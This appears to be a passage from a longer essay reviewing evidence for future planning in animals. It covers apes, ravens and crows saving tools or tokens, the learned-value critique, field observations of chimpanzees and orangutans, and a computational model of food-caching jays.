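In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave bonobos and orangutans a task of this kind. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they trained five animals of each species to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let the ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. To get the fruit, the ape had to take a suitable tool with it and bring it back, because the researchers cleared away whatever it left in the test room.

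The apes succeeded more often than chance would predict. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that they came back with a suitable tool and got the fruit about 30 per cent of the time. If the question is whether any ape can do this, the best animals matter more than the average. An orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials. The researchers tested her and a bonobo named Kuno again with a wait of 14 hours. Dokana returned with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, and Kuno in 8 of 12.

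In a third experiment, two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice. They succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose the hook, so the sight of it did not prompt their choice.

Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out that the apes carried tools only because carrying them had been rewarded. They gave new apes juice for returning with the hook, but provided nothing to use it on. If reward alone were enough, these apes should have learned to bring the hook, but they did so only about 2 times in 16. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, doubts that much can be concluded from this. Two of the four apes never attempted the problem, and the link between the hook and the juice was less clear than in the other experiments, so the apes may have failed to notice it.

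Some apes look after tools without any such training. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, studied an orangutan that had begun hanging up the tool he used to rake in food. He did this mostly when he could expect to need the tool again soon. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* reports that some bonobos in a semi-natural enclosure arrived at a food device already carrying tools, or material to make them from. In both studies, the apes decided for themselves what to keep, rather than choosing from objects offered on a tray. However, the orangutan was only one animal, and his tool was unusually large or heavy, which may be why he hung it up.

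### Passing over fruit for a hose

In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath reported experiments in which apes had to give up fruit to keep a tool. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden learned to drink fruit soup from an apparatus through a plastic hose. The researchers then let each ape choose between the hose and a piece of its favourite fruit, 70 minutes before it could reach the soup. The apes chose the hose more often.

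To test whether the apes wanted the hose only because they associated it with soup, the researchers let them choose twice in a row. An ape that already had a hose had no use for a second, and on the second choice the apes tended to take the fruit. This is quite good evidence that they weren't just taking whichever object they liked best, although having one hose might have made a second less attractive, in the same way that a squirrel may lose interest in acorns after burying several.

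In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the hose with a tool that worked in a similar way but that the apes had never used, and added objects that didn't work. The apes mostly chose the tool that would work. They had never been rewarded for using it, so past rewards with that tool couldn't explain the choice. But an ape could have recognised that it resembled the hose, and animals readily extend what they have learned about one object to another like it. The experiment tested three apes with a rather similar tool, so it weakens the explanation based on past reward but doesn't rule it out.

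### Why some chimpanzees failed to trade

Some chimpanzees found it harder to save a token to trade for food later than to save a tool. Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck taught chimpanzees to trade an object with a person, then tested whether they would collect one for a trade an hour later. *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008) reports that every chimpanzee failed, although three of them succeeded in a tool task like Mulcahy and Call's. Dufour and Sterck concluded that chimpanzees can plan only when the benefit depends solely on their own behaviour.

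Suddendorf and Corballis took the result as a sign that ape foresight is surprisingly poor. But the failure could have other causes. For example, a chimpanzee may not trust a person to turn up and trade, whereas an apparatus stays put. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes how a physical difficulty made gibbons seem mentally limited. They did badly when they had to pick a stick off the ground to pull in food, because gibbons live in trees and their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers put the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes.

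Osvath and Persson repeated the exchange task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik, where keepers routinely trade food for things the apes shouldn't have in their enclosures. The apes first learned to exchange a strip of bent metal for about a fifth of a banana. In one experiment, a person let the ape take one object from a tray holding the strip, a wooden rod, a piece of cloth and a piece of rope. Fifteen minutes later, a different person in another place asked for the strip.

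Naong, a male orangutan, chose the strip in 12 of 13 trials and traded it in 11. Manda, a chimpanzee, chose it in 9 of 13 and traded it all nine times. Dunja, a female orangutan, chose it in 11 of 14 but never traded it, because she kept carrying it into Naong's enclosure, where he took it from her. Osvath and Persson suggest that she may have preferred his company to the reward, a fifth of a banana.

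In a second experiment, the objects lay on the floor of a compartment with no person present. The other chimpanzee, Maria-Magdalena, brought out the strip in 7 of 12 trials and traded it each time. Manda brought it out in all 12 but traded it in only 6. So some chimpanzees can manage a delayed exchange, despite the earlier failure.

Manda's results on the tray raise the same problem as those of the scrub jays that switched foods after their first recovery. She chose wrongly in her first three trials and correctly in every trial from the sixth on. By then, she may have chosen the strip because earlier trades had rewarded that choice or because she had learned from them what to prepare for. Osvath and Persson accept that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

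Monkeys have done worse. Brown capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed a similar exchange task, and long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after extensive step-by-step training.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Kabadayi and Osvath reported in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017) that ravens could do both tasks. They tested five hand-raised adults, four in each task. The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to release food, and to give a person a bottle cap in return for food. The ravens also learned that certain other objects got them no food.

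The researchers then gave each raven a reason to plan by showing it the loaded apparatus when it had no stone, or by sending in a person who asked for a bottle cap when it had none. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. After another wait, it had a chance to use what it had chosen. Some later trays also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once, but taking it meant leaving the stone or bottle cap behind.

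| Experiment | Wait before use | Small treat on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | Almost none | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually used what they had saved. After the 17-hour wait, they succeeded in 89 per cent of trials with the stone and 96 per cent with the bottle cap. In her ninth trial, one female worked out how to open the apparatus without a stone, so the researchers had to leave her out of the later tool tests.

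Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized the first trials, when the ravens had no experience of choosing an object and using it after a delay. The two tasks had eight first trials between them, and the birds chose the useful object in all eight. Guessing among four objects would produce that result about once in 65,000 times.

They also argue that these results can't come from an instinct for storing food, since ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. That is mostly right, but ravens do store food, and these birds saved their stones and bottle caps by hiding them. An inherited habit of hiding things, like the one that leads scrub jays to bury stones, could have helped a raven keep a token until it was needed. It wouldn't explain why the raven chose the token.

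The ravens did better at bartering than apes had in comparable experiments. However, the ravens had 35 training trades before the test, whereas Osvath and Persson's apes needed only 5 to 14 training trials, so the comparison is a poor guide to which species plans better.

### The learned-value objection

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a critique of the raven study later in 2017. They mainly objected that the ravens had already earned food with the useful object and never with the others. A raven might therefore choose a bottle cap because it had come to value bottle caps, without considering what would happen in 15 minutes. Hampton (2019) likewise concludes in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the study does not demonstrate planning.

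Psychologists call this process conditioned reinforcement. Lind gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a clicker just before getting food. The click becomes rewarding in itself, and the rabbit will learn to do things that produce only a click. A bottle cap that a raven has traded for food 35 times could become rewarding in the same way. Lind later used a computer simulation of learning through conditioned reinforcement to reproduce the main patterns in the raven study and Mulcahy and Call's ape study.

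Learned value predicts the ravens' good choices even on the first trials, because they had already earned food with the object, although the delay was new to them. It can also explain why they passed over a treat, if a bottle cap had become worth more to them than a small piece of food. It works much less well for cases where nobody trained the animal, such as the zoo chimpanzee that gathered stones to throw at visitors.

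Children's behaviour suggests that the objection can apply in practice. In a 2018 experiment by Kirsten Dickerson and colleagues, young children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. Both objects had been useful before, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose no better than chance, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. So a child who passes an ordinary spoon test, with one valuable object among several worthless ones, may not have been thinking about the future problem.

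### The ravens' defenders reply

Kabadayi and Osvath had anticipated part of this criticism with their fourth experiment. If a raven chooses a bottle cap only for its own value, they argued, the length of the wait should make no difference. The ravens took the stone or bottle cap about 73 per cent of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and every time when they could use it almost at once. By their reasoning, the birds were taking into account how long they would have to wait for the reward.

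This doesn't seem decisive. Animals generally learn better from rewards that follow quickly, so an object that brings a reward at once should become more attractive without any foresight. The ravens also walked past the apparatus or the trading partner just before they chose, which could have reminded them of the food. According to Lind, the researchers ran this experiment last, when the birds had obtained even more food with the same objects.

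Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered their critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. The ravens meet that definition, but so does Lind's simulation, which can't imagine anything. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as planning. Behavior that meets the definition is worth studying, but it doesn't show whether a raven chose the bottle cap by predicting the trade.

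I think a defender's best reply comes from Osvath and Persson's paper and concerns a case where learned value wrongly predicted success. Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had earned food with their token many times and had shown that they understood what it was for, yet they didn't collect it for a later trade. If past rewards were enough to make an animal pick up a token, those chimpanzees should have succeeded. Something else must help an animal connect the object with a situation it can't see, but it need not be foresight. The successful apes may simply have had more experience of people as reliable trading partners, as Osvath and Persson themselves suggest.

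### Crows that had to choose between useful tools

The obvious remedy is to offer the animal several tools that it has already used to get food, and vary which one it will need. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test with wild-caught crows on the island of Grande Terre. Suddendorf and Taylor, who had both criticised the raven study, worked on it with Clayton. The team included people who had interpreted earlier experiments generously and others who had been sceptical, and it registered its plan in advance.

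The crows first learned to use three tools: a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook-shaped piece to work a dispenser. They then learned a routine in which a crow saw an apparatus with food in it for a minute, then moved to the next compartment, where the apparatus was out of sight. Five minutes later, it could choose one item from a box containing the three tools, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, the researchers let it return to the apparatus with its choice.

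During this training, the apparatus was always the tube. The researchers used the platform and the dispenser as part of the routine only in the test.

| Stage | What the crow saw | Food in the box | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tube with meat | Apple | Stick |
| Training | Tube with apple | Meat | Meat |
| Test | Platform with meat | Apple | Stone |
| Test | Dispenser with meat | Apple | Hook |

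Crows much prefer meat to apple, so when the tube held only apple, the best choice was to ignore the tools and eat the meat in the box. A crow that had simply learned to take the stick would get this wrong.

Nine crows began the experiment. Three didn't master the tools and two never learned the routine. The other four learned the routine in 20 to 25 trials and went on to the test, which had ten trials that alternated between the platform and the dispenser. One crow chose the right tool in 9 of the 10 trials, two did so in 7 and one in 3.

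A crow that chose based on past rewards in the routine should have kept choosing the stick, which was never right in the test. A crow that always chose the stone, or always the hook, would have scored 5 out of 10. To score 7 or 9, a crow had to change its choice according to the apparatus it had seen. The crows showed no sign of improving over the ten trials, so they probably weren't learning the answers during the test.

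The researchers compared these scores with random choices among five objects, which would produce 7 or more correct choices less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the crows, because they never chose the ball or the apple in the test and may have learned to ignore them. Random choices among only the three tools would produce a score of 7 or more about 2 per cent of the time, and Boeckle and colleagues found that three of the four crows still did significantly better than chance.

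A stricter test is to compare the crows with one that had somehow ruled out the stick and was guessing between the stone and the hook. Such a crow would score 7 or more about 17 per cent of the time, so the two crows' scores of 7 are weak evidence on their own. But the four crows together made 26 correct choices out of 40, and four guessing crows would do at least that well in about 4 per cent of experiments. A crow would also have little reason to rule out the stick unless it remembered that the apparatus it had just seen was not the tube.

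This is the best answer so far to at least the simple form of the learned-value objection, because the three successful crows were not just picking the tool that had brought them the most reward in the past. New Caledonian crows use stick tools in the wild, so they may inherit a readiness to handle and keep tools, but that would not explain how they chose which one to keep. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools, and the local population does not use hooks.

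### What the crows may not have been planning

Boeckle and colleagues say they can't completely rule out learning by association. The crows had already learned that the stone goes with the platform. Seeing the platform might bring the stone to mind, and a crow that remembered what it had seen well enough might then choose the stone five minutes later without expecting to get back to the platform in another ten.

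The researchers suggest testing this by letting the crow see the platform, then removing or destroying it in front of the crow before offering the same box. A crow that expects to use the stone should now take the apple, since the stone has become useless, while a crow that merely connects stones with platforms should still take the stone. This would be a kind of outcome devaluation. It would have to come as a surprise, because over many trials the crow could learn to take the apple whenever a platform disappeared.

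The crows wanted meat throughout, just as the apes wanted fruit and the ravens wanted a better treat, so none of these experiments counts against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. An experimenter could add specific satiety to the crow design by letting a crow fill up on meat and then choose between a tool for getting meat later and a tool for getting something else.

### Preparing for two possible outcomes

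In all these experiments, the animal had only one future event to prepare for. People also prepare for events that may not happen, as when someone packs both sunglasses and an umbrella. In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf published a simple test of this ability, with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter drops an item into the top, and it falls out of one of two exits at the bottom. Nobody can tell which, so the only sure way to catch the item is to put a hand under each exit.

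Ninety children aged two to four and eight apes (chimpanzees and orangutans) took the test. Most of the four-year-olds covered both exits on their first attempt. The apes, like the two-year-olds, usually covered only one.

Covering only one exit is some evidence that apes don't consider two incompatible outcomes at once, but it still catches the item about half the time. An ape satisfied with that success rate may have no reason to try anything else. It may also wrongly think it knows where the item will fall, or not understand how the tube works.

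In a more encouraging 2023 study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees could keep two pieces of food if they protected them from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to protect both pieces when they couldn't tell which one the person would try to take than when they could.

The difference may lie partly in the task. Osvath and Persson mention evidence that chimpanzees handle competition more easily than cooperation, and losing food they can already see may matter more to them than missing a falling treat. The result makes it hard to maintain that chimpanzees never prepare for more than one outcome, but it is less clear that they were thinking about alternatives. A chimpanzee that guards any food that seems to be in danger could guard both pieces without realising that the person will try to take only one.

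## Observations of apes: planning without food stores

The tool experiments show what apes can do when people set them a problem, but an ability seen in a zoo may be of little use in a forest. In *What animals do not do or fail to find*, Janmaat (2019) counted seven studies of whether captive chimpanzees act for a future need and one of wild chimpanzees. The wild study was her own and looked at whether chimpanzees plan for breakfast.

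### Getting up early for figs

In a study published in 2014, Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five adult female chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Ivory Coast for 275 full days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. They recorded where each chimpanzee slept, when she left her nest and where she first ate. Some of the breakfasts were figs. Figs stay ripe only briefly and attract more animal species than any other plant genus, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find the tree stripped.

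The females left earlier for figs, often before sunrise, but only when the tree was far away. They reached distant fig trees at about the same time of day as near ones. For other foods they sometimes left up to two hours later. One of these was the panda nut, which only chimpanzees can open, so there was no hurry. Leopards also gave them good reason to wait for daylight. Yong (2014), in *The Early Chimp Gets The Fig*, mentions that one of the chimpanzees had recently lost a son to a leopard.

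Simpler explanations fit these results badly. If the smell of figs had drawn the chimpanzees out of their nests, they would have left earliest for the nearest trees. If the chimpanzees that happened to get up early had found figs and late risers had been left to eat something else, the late risers should have checked some stripped fig trees on their way, but they never did. The females are also unlikely to have learned each journey by repetition, because a fig tree is empty after about two visits and Taï chimpanzees build their nests in a new place 98 per cent of the time.

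Leaving earlier for a more distant tree looks like model-based planning, because the chimpanzee has to consider how long the journey will be from a place where she has probably never slept before. She may still have learned a general rule to hurry for figs.

A chimpanzee's behavior after waking is weak evidence about the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since she is presumably hungry by then. Where she chose to sleep is better evidence. Females nested closer to the route to the next morning's food when that food was figs, even after Janmaat and colleagues accounted for chimpanzees that had run out of daylight on their way to the tree. A female that has finished eating for the day and sleeps near tomorrow's figs seems to be preparing for tomorrow's hunger. However, nobody measured the chimpanzees' appetites, and with fruit so scarce they may have gone to bed hungry.

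Chimpanzees may also build their nests to suit the coming night's weather. Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, measured nests in a cold, wet mountain forest in Rwanda. In 9 of 14 comparisons, the overnight weather explained the chimpanzees' choices better than the weather when they built the nest. Most of the differences were small, and warm nights usually followed warm evenings. A chimpanzee could also respond to falling air pressure or rising humidity without anticipating the night's weather, much as a chickadee stores more food when the days are short.

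### Carrying tools to termites

*Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) is based on about 25 hours of film from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo. Chimpanzees there catch termites with a fishing probe, a plant stem with a frayed tip. At underground nests they must first make a tunnel with a stout puncturing stick, while at mounds they may need a twig to clear an exit hole.

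The chimpanzees had brought along 190 of the 239 fishing probes whose origin the researchers could establish. They never brought twigs, which are easy to find anywhere. They usually picked up puncturing sticks at the nest, where a stick from an earlier visit can stay usable for months. They brought puncturing sticks only to underground nests, and on seven occasions a chimpanzee arrived with both a puncturing stick and a fishing probe.

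So the chimpanzees mostly carried what they would need and might not find on arrival. The main doubt is when they decided to do this. The cameras covered only a small area around each termite nest, and the preferred plants grew about six metres away on average, so in many cases a chimpanzee could have seen the nest, picked a stem and walked into view. It could also have learned to connect a certain kind of stem with termites. Musgrave and colleagues class most of this behaviour as planning for a current need, since a chimpanzee that picks a probe probably wants termites already.

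### Orangutans that call before they travel

Adult male orangutans with large cheek pads face one direction while giving a loud call that carries for more than a kilometre. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, compared the direction of 1,169 calls by 15 males in Sumatra with the direction in which each male later travelled. Unrelated directions would differ by 90 degrees on average. After a male's first unprovoked call of the day, the typical difference was 45 degrees an hour later and still less than 90 degrees after eight hours.

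The evening calls are the most relevant to foresight. The sample included 41 unprovoked calls that males gave just before settling for the night. The next day, the males' direction of travel typically differed from the direction of the call by 50 to 70 degrees, and it stayed closer to the call's direction than expected by chance until about four in the afternoon. Females that had heard the call kept roughly the same distance from the male the next morning, while other males moved further away.

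Van Schaik and colleagues tested whether the males had simply kept going in the same direction by looking at 18 evening calls that pointed well away from the male's direction during his last hour of travel. These calls predicted his direction only from about noon to three o'clock the next day, which is weak evidence against that explanation. A male might also remember which way he called and keep to it, as a migrating bird keeps to a heading, without having a destination in mind. The researchers reply that males, unlike migrating birds, change direction and give a new call when they do.

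The bigger problem is that one dominant male, Arno, gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. The main statistical tests treated the calls as independent, but 30 calls by Arno are much weaker evidence about orangutans than one call each by 30 males would be.

### Santino's stones

The most famous case of ape planning also depends on a single male. Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo, threw stones at visitors across the moat around his island. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, recount how keepers noticed him throwing more stones than usual over several days in 1997. They searched the island and found five piles of stones on the shore facing the visitors' area. A keeper who hid and watched him in the mornings saw him take stones out of the moat and pile them up hours before he threw them. The next year he began breaking off pieces of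 concrete and adding them to the piles.

Santino was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. Mathias Osvath considers this difference important. *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* quotes his view that an animal plans for a future state only if its main mental state while preparing differs from the one it will have later. But a squirrel that buries a nut when it is full also meets that condition. The missiles Santino made from concrete are more persuasive evidence of planning, because no known instinct leads chimpanzees to make missiles and put them aside for later.

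Osvath and Karvonen observed Santino at the start of the 2010 season, when only guided groups could visit. Each time he made a noisy display with concrete in his hand, the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled towards them, stopped to bite an apple he had picked out of the water, and suddenly threw from close range. The next day, after two more failed attempts, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors and hid concrete under it near the visitors' area, and hiding his missiles became his preferred method.

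Nobody recorded how the first piles began. Santino may have put stones on the shore for some other reason, found them useful when visitors arrived, and enjoyed the result. Picking up a stone might then have reminded him of putting it there, as the mnemonic association hypothesis proposes for jays. Osvath and Karvonen accept that the habit could have begun by accident, but doubt that association alone explains the long delays and the concrete. They seem right about the concrete. The hay is harder to interpret, because he may have been hiding his missiles from the staff, who removed them at the end of each day.

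### What one animal can show

If Santino did plan, his case is enough to disprove the claim that no chimpanzee can. Observing him repeatedly makes coincidence less likely, but it cannot establish how common his ability was. Keepers look after a great many chimpanzees, and scientists are more likely to write about one that stockpiles stones than about the others.

Repeated observation also leaves the causes uncertain, because Santino learned something about throwing from each throw. An experiment can help even with a single animal. Mulcahy, for example, varied whether his orangutan could expect to need the raking tool again. On days when Santino had no stones to gather, his keepers could have taught him that a flag meant the zoo was closed, and then raised the flag one morning when there were stones. A chimpanzee that gathers stones because it expects visitors should leave them in the moat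 the first time this happens. No one can try this now, because Santino died after chimpanzees escaped at the zoo in December 2022 (The Local, *Another escaped chimpanzee dies Furuviksparken zoo confirms*, 2022).

### A tortoise in a tree

Still, wild apes are not known to hoard food. Pika, Klein and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) exploit tortoises (Kinixys erosa) via percussive technology* that, among primates, researchers had previously suggested food storage only in early members of the human lineage. The paper describes one possible exception in Gabon. The top-ranking male of a chimpanzee community ate about half a tortoise in a tree, wedged the rest into a fork, and slept in another tree about 100 metres away. He came back thirteen hours later and finished it.

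He may have saved the meat for breakfast, or he may have had enough, put it down and remembered it when he woke up hungry. Pika and colleagues point out that he could have dropped it instead, which is a fair point, but a tree fork is also an easy place to put something down. They saw this once in 38 encounters with tortoises, so even if he was saving food, the behavior is hardly habitual.

### Why a planner might store nothing

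An animal that can foresee hunger will still store food only if storing is worth the effort, and for an ape in a rainforest it often isn't. Chimpanzees can eat hundreds of plant foods, according to *Wild Chimpanzee Welfare*, so when one runs out they can often turn to another. *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* describes their fruit as widely scattered and highly seasonal, but no winter cuts off their food supply for months.

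Ripe fruit also rots quickly, and monkeys, birds and other chimpanzees would eat much of any store. A store would often be in the wrong place too, because apes move around. The Sumatran males travelled about a kilometre a day through ranges of at least 2,000 hectares.

Suppose a chimpanzee has eaten all she wants in a fig tree at dusk. In this invented example, if she picks more figs and hides them, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will be edible and still there in the morning. If she leaves them on the tree, sleeps nearby and gets up before the monkeys, the chance is 60 per cent. Leaving them is the better choice, and it also saves her the work of picking them. The Taï females' early starts are a plan of this kind, in which the chimpanzee goes to the food instead of moving it.

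Remembering where food grows can also partly replace storing it. Janmaat followed one female ape over three years and found that she was more likely to check a tree if she had fed there often, or found a lot of fruit there, in earlier years.

### Foragers who share at once

People are the clearest case of planners who store little, because nobody doubts that they can plan. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return from delayed-return societies. In immediate-return societies, people eat food within a few days of getting it and do little to process or store it. His examples included the Hadza of northern Tanzania, with whom he had lived. In delayed-return societies, people invest work in things that pay off later, such as boats, fish traps and stores of food.

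The Hadza prepare for the future in other ways. Men make bows and poisoned arrows before they need them. But when a hunter kills a large animal, the rest of the camp expects a share, and anyone who kept a large private store would face constant demands for it.

As with squirrels, a hoarder gains an advantage over its neighbours only if it is more likely than they are to eat what it stores. If everyone in camp has an equal claim to the meat a man dries, he does the work of drying it but gets no more than anyone else.

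Sharing may partly serve as a way of storing, if a hunter who feeds his neighbours today can expect them to feed him next month. But Woodburn argued that sharing in these societies is not a form of exchange, and people who rarely bring in meat still get their portion. Even if sharing does work this way, the hunter builds up goodwill rather than a store of food.

### Storing without foresight, and foresight without storing

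Siberian hamsters are the reverse case, because they hoard heavily but show little sign of foresight. Whether an animal hoards is therefore poor evidence of whether it plans.

The comparison has weak points. Few people have looked for foresight in hamsters, which might do better in a planning test than their reputation suggests. The great apes are closely related and may not store food because their common ancestor didn't, so they count for much less than several independent cases. Their foresight is also in dispute. Among birds, the best evidence of planning comes from species that do store food. This may be partly because researchers chose to study jays for their food storing, but it could also mean that storing food favours the evolution of foresight. Boyle and Brown warn that different food-storing species may rely on different mechanisms, so neither jays nor hamsters can represent food-storing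 animals in general.

Comparing human societies avoids most of these problems. The peoples of the northwest coast of North America dried and stored large quantities of salmon, while the Hadza stored very little food. Both could plan equally well, so the difference must lie in their circumstances and customs. Foresight therefore doesn't always lead to accumulation, but it may still make an animal quicker to accumulate when conditions favour it.

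The two apes that may have stored something fit that idea, though two anecdotes can't establish it. The male with the tortoise was alone, so no companions could beg for the meat, and he slept close by. Santino's stones didn't rot, other animals didn't eat them, and he lived on the same small island as his piles.

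## Computer models that reproduce the results without planning

The hypotheses about jays are vague partly because they are stated only in words. For example, digging up a foul worm might make a jay less inclined to bury the next one, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how much less. To build a computer model, researchers have to specify the amount. They can then put simulated jays through the same experiments as real ones and compare the results.

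*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, a 2023 study by Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner, does this for 28 published experiments. The simulated jays in its main model, the Plastic Caching Model, never look ahead when they store food. Each jay has a hunger for every kind of food and a memory of what it stored, where and how long ago. It also has a set of caching weights, which control how readily it stores each food in each place. ("Plastic" means that experience can change these weights.)

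### Hunger and the age of a memory

A number *h* between 0 and 1 represents the jay's hunger for one food. It changes at the rate

−*h* / *D* while that food is in the jay's stomach, and

(1 − *h*) / *A* once the stomach is empty of it.

*D* is a digestion time of up to 20 minutes, and *A* is an appetite time of 50 to 300 minutes. If *A* is 100 minutes, a jay that starts with no hunger reaches a hunger of 0.63 after 100 minutes and 0.99 after nearly eight hours. Because each food has its own *h*, a jay that fills up on peanuts still wants kibble, as happens in specific satiety.

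The memory has seven layers. When a jay buries a cricket in a tray, a connection forms between the tray's look and position and a "cricket" cell in the first layer. The connection moves to the second layer the next day, and to later layers as the cache ages. When the jay sees the tray again, the cricket cell in the connection's current layer becomes active, so the layer shows how old the cache is. The first four layers cover a day each, and the last three cover days four to seven, days seven to fifteen, and anything older.

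For each food and layer, the jay also learns how fresh to expect the food to be. If *g* is the expected freshness and *F* is what the jay finds (1 for fresh, 0 for spoiled), then *g* changes by

*a* × (*F* − *g*),

where *a* is a learning rate. Suppose that *g* for three-day-old crickets starts at 1 and *a* is 0.5. After two encounters with rotten crickets, *g* is 0.25. When the jay then sees another tray in which it buried crickets three days ago, the same cell becomes active, and the jay searches for peanuts instead.

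Real jays did this too, and they seemed to be combining a memory with new information to predict what they would find. The model reproduces this behavior with only one learned value for all three-day-old crickets. That value is a small prediction about freshness, but the simulated jay uses it only to decide where to dig, not what to store.

Unlike a person, a simulated jay that finds crickets rotten after three days won't assume that they are also rotten after five, because five-day-old crickets belong to a different layer, whose value has not changed. Brea and colleagues suggest testing real jays at delays they have not experienced, which would show whether their memory works this way.

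### How recovery changes what the jay stores next

The jay's readiness to store a food in a tray is

*w*(position) + *w*(appearance) + *v* × *h* + *b*,

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The two *w*s are the caching weights for that food, one for the tray's position and one for its appearance. The term *v* × *h* makes the jay readier to store food it is hungry for, and *b* is a general tendency to store. The jay considers its options at random and carries one out if its readiness exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. Over time, it therefore stores food roughly in proportion to its readiness.

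When the jay looks for food it remembers burying, the result changes each of the two weights.

| What the jay finds | Change in the caching weight *w* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls by *m* × *w* |
| Spoiled food | Falls by *s* × *w* |
| Fresh food | Rises by *f* × *e* × (1 − *w*) |

Here *m*, *s* and *f* are learning rates, and *e* is how ready the jay is to eat the food at that moment.

This model is a quantitative version of the mnemonic association hypothesis. It also explains how a result can affect a decision the jay made days earlier. The sight of the tray brings back the memory of the food, which reactivates the simulated nerve cells involved in the decision to store it. A signal of success or failure then strengthens or weakens the connection between those cells. The signal has to arrive within seconds of the reactivation, and experiments in several brain areas provide evidence for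 this kind of learning.

In an experiment by Selvino de Kort and colleagues (2007), scrub jays could bury worms in tray A, while a clear cover blocked tray B. The next day, the researchers uncovered B. They had secretly moved four birds' worms from A to B and left another four birds' worms in place. After two rounds, the birds could use either tray. Those whose worms had been moved preferred B, and the others preferred A. In the model, each empty hole in A lowers A's weight. If *m* is 0.1, for example, ten empty holes reduce a weight of 0.6 to about 0.2.

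The factor *e* accounts for the jays that switched foods in the satiety experiments. In an invented example, a jay full of kibble digs up five fresh peanuts and five fresh pieces of kibble. Its readiness to eat is 0.8 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble, both weights start at 0.5, and *f* is 0.4. If its appetite stays the same throughout, the weight rises to 0.93 for peanuts but only to 0.59 for kibble. One round of recovery can therefore be enough to reverse which food the jay stores more of.

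In this model, the jay switches from kibble to peanuts because it becomes keener to store peanuts, not because it becomes less keen to store kibble. Suddendorf and Corballis doubted that the real jays had stored more of the food they were going to want. If they were right, the model produces an increase in storing the wanted food, when the real change was a decrease in storing the unwanted food.

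### Why simulated jays store nuts in the no-breakfast room

Rewards at recovery can't explain the breakfast experiment, because the jays had only one evening to store nuts. Brea and colleagues therefore added a second rule. While a jay's hunger for a food is above 0.99, its caching weight for that food in its current location rises at the rate

(1 − *w*) / *T*,

where *T* is between 100 and 500 minutes.

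This example uses invented weights, with one per room for simplicity. Both weights start at 0.2, and *T* is 300 minutes. The jay spends two hours in the no-breakfast room on each of three mornings, hungry the whole time, and the weight there rises to 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.76. In the other room the jay starts eating straight away, so its hunger soon drops below 0.99 and the weight stays at about 0.2. That evening, hunger and the general tendency to store together add 0.1 to both weights, so the jay's readiness to store is 0.86 for the no-breakfast room and 0.30 for the other. It puts about 15 of its 20 nuts in the no-breakfast room and 5 in the other.

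The simulated result is close to what the real jays did, though only because the numbers were easy to choose. The simulated jay stores more food wherever it has been very hungry, without any expectation about the next morning.

The model reproduces the result of Raby's second experiment, which offered peanuts in one room and kibble in the other and was meant to rule out this explanation. Each simulated jay has a separate hunger for each food. A jay that has eaten peanuts is still hungry for kibble, so its weight for kibble rises in the peanut room, and it later stores kibble there, as the real jays did.

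This requires the rather strong assumption that a breakfast of peanuts does nothing to reduce a jay's hunger for kibble. A jay full of peanuts may well eat some kibble, but it is probably less hungry for it than after a night without food. Researchers could check by measuring how much kibble jays eat after a peanut breakfast and after no breakfast.

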